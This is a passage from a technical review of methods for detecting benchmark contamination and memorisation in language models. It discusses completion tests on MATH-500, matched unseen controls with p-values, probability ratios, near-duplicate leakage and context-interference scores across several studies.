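The low result may be a correct measure of memorised wording, because the further training may have erased the text. But it is misleading as a test for contamination, because the base model very probably trained on these problems and the distilled model inherited its weights. The distilled model may also have kept the benefit of the leak after losing the wording. Anand presents the case only as a possible miss. Reinforcement learning can hide contamination from detectors, as discussed earlier, but the post-training studies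 Anand cites do not cover distillation.

Anand's other check compares flags with the training data. Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from pre-training. Olmo 3's training data had no searchable index, so Anand searched the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough.

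The words appeared for 183 of 346 problems, usually only a few times. Most of the matches were in the kind of mathematical data that the developers later cleaned. Only 28 problems had a match in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of ordinary web text, and these are the most likely to have stayed in Olmo 3's pre-training data.

At a 60% prefix, the test flagged one of those 28 problems and 16 of the 163 with no match in either collection. The test therefore did not flag problems more often when Olmo 3 had been exposed to them, and Anand concludes that predictable wording explains the flags better than recall does.

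The sample is too small to support much more than this. If exposure made no difference and the flag rate were about 10% in both groups, one flag or none among 28 problems would happen more than a fifth of the time. A few copies of a problem in a huge training set may also leave no memorisation to detect. The result can't be turned into a miss rate because nobody has established which problems Olmo 3 was trained on.

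### Anand's recommendations

Anand makes six recommendations:

- Report flags by the number of words left, or require a minimum remainder of about 15 words.
- Use prefixes of at most 60%.
- Prefer exact match to a ROUGE-L threshold, and never interpret an average ROUGE-L without a baseline from matched unseen items.
- Run the test on new problems in the same style and publish the false-alarm rate.
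- Calibrate against other model families on the same items.
- Treat a negative result as weak evidence.

The minimum remainder excludes the most problems of these. At a 60% prefix, only 160 of the 500 MATH-500 problems have 15 words or more left, so a tester would discard about two-thirds of the benchmark. The ROUGE-L rule still separates the models on the remaining problems, flagging 12.5% of them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.5% for Olmo 3. Cutting earlier would keep more problems, though a short prefix may not be enough to trigger recall.

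The audit's evidence is limited. It has 60 true negatives, all from one competition, and covers only mathematics. It includes no base models, although these have shown the strongest recall in other work. It also tests only free-running completions, and scores under teacher forcing could have quite different error rates. General research on memorisation gives some idea of what to expect from teacher-forced scores.

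### Matched unseen text

Anand's AIME problems are a small example of a control that Cooper and colleagues consider essential. They argue that a model's success on its training text is evidence of memorisation only if the same procedure fails on comparable text from outside the training data. In their extreme example, they tell the model to repeat a passage word for word. OLMo 2 32B Instruct did this correctly for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of new ones. The first figure alone could be mistaken for evidence of memorisation.

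They turn the comparison into a statistical test. The tester scores *N* unseen controls, then gives each candidate item a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate and the controls were all unseen and come from the same population, the candidate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Flagging only items with p ≤ 0.01 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. That limit may not hold if the candidate comes from a different population.

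The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of controls. With Anand's 60 problems it is 1/61, or 1.6%, so a tester who applied this rule to 500 unseen benchmark items should still expect about eight false alarms. Getting the rate down to 0.1% takes at least 999 controls, far more than a yearly competition can supply.

Cooper and colleagues tried the approach on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the training data ended. The table shows how often greedy decoding from a 50-token prefix reproduced the rest of the passage exactly.

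| Length of the remainder | Training passages | Unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

At ten tokens, the model reproduced unseen text about a quarter as often as training text. At 50 tokens, it reproduced only one unseen passage, which contained older text. This agrees with Anand's results on short remainders, although the subject matter is different and the model is much larger.

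The one-token row gives next-token accuracy at the first position after the prefix. Seen and unseen text differ there by only seven points. On a remainder of 20 tokens, accuracy would typically vary by about 11 points by chance, even if hits were independent. Next-token accuracy therefore can't identify typical leaked items individually. An average over hundreds of items could detect a seven-point difference, provided that the control items were equally predictable. Strongly memorised items would stand out more, because the seven-point difference comes from Wikipedia passages, most of which were probably not memorised.

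The probability a model gives to the whole remainder is a better test of memorisation than an exact match. Cooper and colleagues set a threshold for each length that about 0.1% of unseen passages would exceed. The threshold was a probability of 0.95 for ten tokens and 0.0000089 for 50. After subtracting the expected false alarms, they counted 1.06% of the training passages as memorised at ten tokens and 2.64% at 50. Greedy decoding had reproduced only 0.74% at 50 tokens, so exact match had missed some memorised passages.

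These results support using teacher forcing with long remainders, but they also show that no single threshold works in every case. The right threshold depends on the model and on the length and kind of text. A tester who scores arithmetic problems against a threshold set on Wikipedia text would probably get many false positives.

Finding good controls is hard. Twelve of the 5,000 passages used as unseen controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the estimated rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold, because a few leaked controls with high scores had pushed the threshold up. Leaked controls make the test miss memorised text, while controls that are harder to predict than the benchmark produce more false alarms than the calculation allows. New benchmark questions used as controls can have both problems, since their writers may reuse old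 material or make the questions harder.

### Phrases that are likely anywhere

Matched controls are sometimes unavailable. Tiwari and colleagues' ratio, described earlier, instead compares the probability of a remainder after its own prefix with its average probability after unrelated prefixes. They count a passage as memorised only if this ratio is high and the remainder is also reasonably probable in itself.

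One test of whether the ratio measures memorisation used a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, then retrained 50 times with a different passage left out each time. The drop in a passage's probability when it is left out directly measures how much that probability depended on training on the passage. Across the 50 passages, this drop had a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio is therefore useful for ranking passages, but it is not a substitute for retraining.

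They also applied the new definition to 1,000 passages from a public data-extraction challenge, each of which occurs only once in the training data. About 40% of those that counted as memorised under the older definition failed the new one, so a successful completion may not be good evidence of memorisation even when a passage occurs only once.

A tester could apply the discount to token-by-token scores by dividing the probability of each token, or of the whole remainder, by its average probability after unrelated prefixes. This would reduce the credit for "Express your answer as a common fraction", which is likely after almost any mathematics problem. It would do little about a remainder that follows from its own problem. That seems to be the larger difficulty, since Anand's prediction failed and the shared style of MATH-500 explained only 21% of flags.

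Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 random prefixes from the training data for each remainder, but most open-weight models come without that data. They have not validated the method on instruction-tuned models. Their threshold is the average ratio for some easily predicted text, so it doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, separate guesses from recall by looking inside the model. They studied passages from the Pile for which Pythia models, given a 32-token prefix, reproduce the remaining 32 tokens exactly. They classify a completion as a guess if the text follows a repeating or counting pattern, or if the remainder overlaps heavily with the prefix. They call the rest recall.

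They then trained small neural networks to predict each text's class from Pythia's attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The networks achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 89% for each class, with unmemorised text as a third class. Guesses were associated with the model's lower layers and recall with its upper ones. This is some evidence that guessing and recall work differently, at least in Pythia.

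The overlap rule is easy to apply to a benchmark, and it would catch lists, tables and repetitive code. It would miss the question "How many rolls does the baker still have left?", which is mostly predictable even though it shares few words with the text before it.

### Text that developers removed from the training data

A completion can also be evidence of exposure without showing that the exact item was in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data, trained new models on the rest and repeated the test. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

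When the researchers searched the training data for text similar to a few of these passages, they found near-duplicates every time. One passage was a version of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added, and a model can learn nearly all of it from the original. Others were lists of months or prices, which are easy to continue. After the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, models trained on the remaining data completed only about 1% of the targets. These were mainly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

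Cooper and colleagues object to using this as evidence that completion tests are unreliable. They argue that a near-duplicate of a training passage is effectively part of the training data, so completing it does show memorisation. This seems the better view for benchmarks, because a copy of a test question with one word changed is still contamination, and a tester would want to find it. On this view, the only real false alarms are completions of predictable patterns.

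The experiment limits what a tester can accuse a developer of, because a developer may have deleted every exact copy of a benchmark in good faith and still have trained on slightly altered versions. Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could do this on purpose. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a new text, with tokens replaced at random or the capitals scrambled. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original when about half the tokens in each copy were wrong. The completion test detected this leak, which a search for shared runs of words would have missed.

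Teacher forcing should make near-copies easier to detect. If a model was trained on a version in which the baker sells 42 rolls, it may predict "42" where the benchmark has "39". That one difference reduces exact match to zero but counts as only one miss under teacher forcing. However, a high average score could come from either an exact copy or a close one. The positions of the misses might help tell them apart, since isolated misses at names and numbers would suggest an altered version, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

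### A direct trial of token-by-token scores

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, provide more direct evidence about scores under teacher forcing. They have a model predict the same token twice, first with only the true text before it, then with excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset as well. They expect the excerpts to help with unfamiliar material, because they show the topic and style, but to be more likely to interfere with memorised material.

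The score is the share of changed predictions that go from right to wrong when extra text is added. In one patent from Pythia's training data, the extra text corrected two predictions and spoiled eleven, a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it corrected ten and spoiled one, a score of 1/11, or 0.09. Only about a tenth of all predictions change, so to save effort the method tests at most 16 tokens per document, chosen from words that also appear in the extra text.

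Lau and colleagues tested 11 base models with known training data and measured how well each method separated the datasets a model had seen from those it had not. They calculated AUROC over whole datasets instead of single questions, and 50% again means a method did no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the text | 58.5% |
| Log-probability of the least probable tokens | 59.9% |
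| Free-running completion of 50 tokens | 73.2% |
| Log-probability adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | 75.9% |
| Predictions with and without extra text | 95.2% |
| Log-probabilities with and without extra text | 96.1% |

The poor result for average log-probability shows that raw token-by-token scores can be misleading. Some text is easier to predict than other text, and without a baseline this difference outweighs the effect of memorisation. The two best methods remove much of the difference by comparing each prediction with the same model's prediction for the same token. Free-running completion also did better than average log-probability, so teacher forcing is not always more accurate.

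The trial does not show how teacher forcing would perform with the baseline that Cooper and colleagues recommend. The seen and unseen datasets often differed in subject and date as well as exposure, which makes a raw probability look worse and may make the new method look better. The best results are for whole datasets, and the method's AUROC fell to 76.1% when the researchers compared individual documents from a question-and-answer site in the training data with unseen MATH-500 problems.

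Instruction tuning mostly left the signal intact. The AUROC stayed the same or rose slightly for the Pythia and RWKV models, and fell from 91.0% to 85.9% for OLMo 7B. Anand's distilled models had lost almost all their specific recall, but they were trained and tested differently, so the results don't conflict.

Stronger models were harder to test. Lau and colleagues tested five commercial models through their public interfaces, using text from 2026, including 25 AIME problems, as a control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, so their results were unusable. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between older datasets and the new controls. MMLU scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models. The models may not have memorised MMLU, but Lau and colleagues suspect that they already predict such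 text so accurately that the extra context changes few of their predictions.
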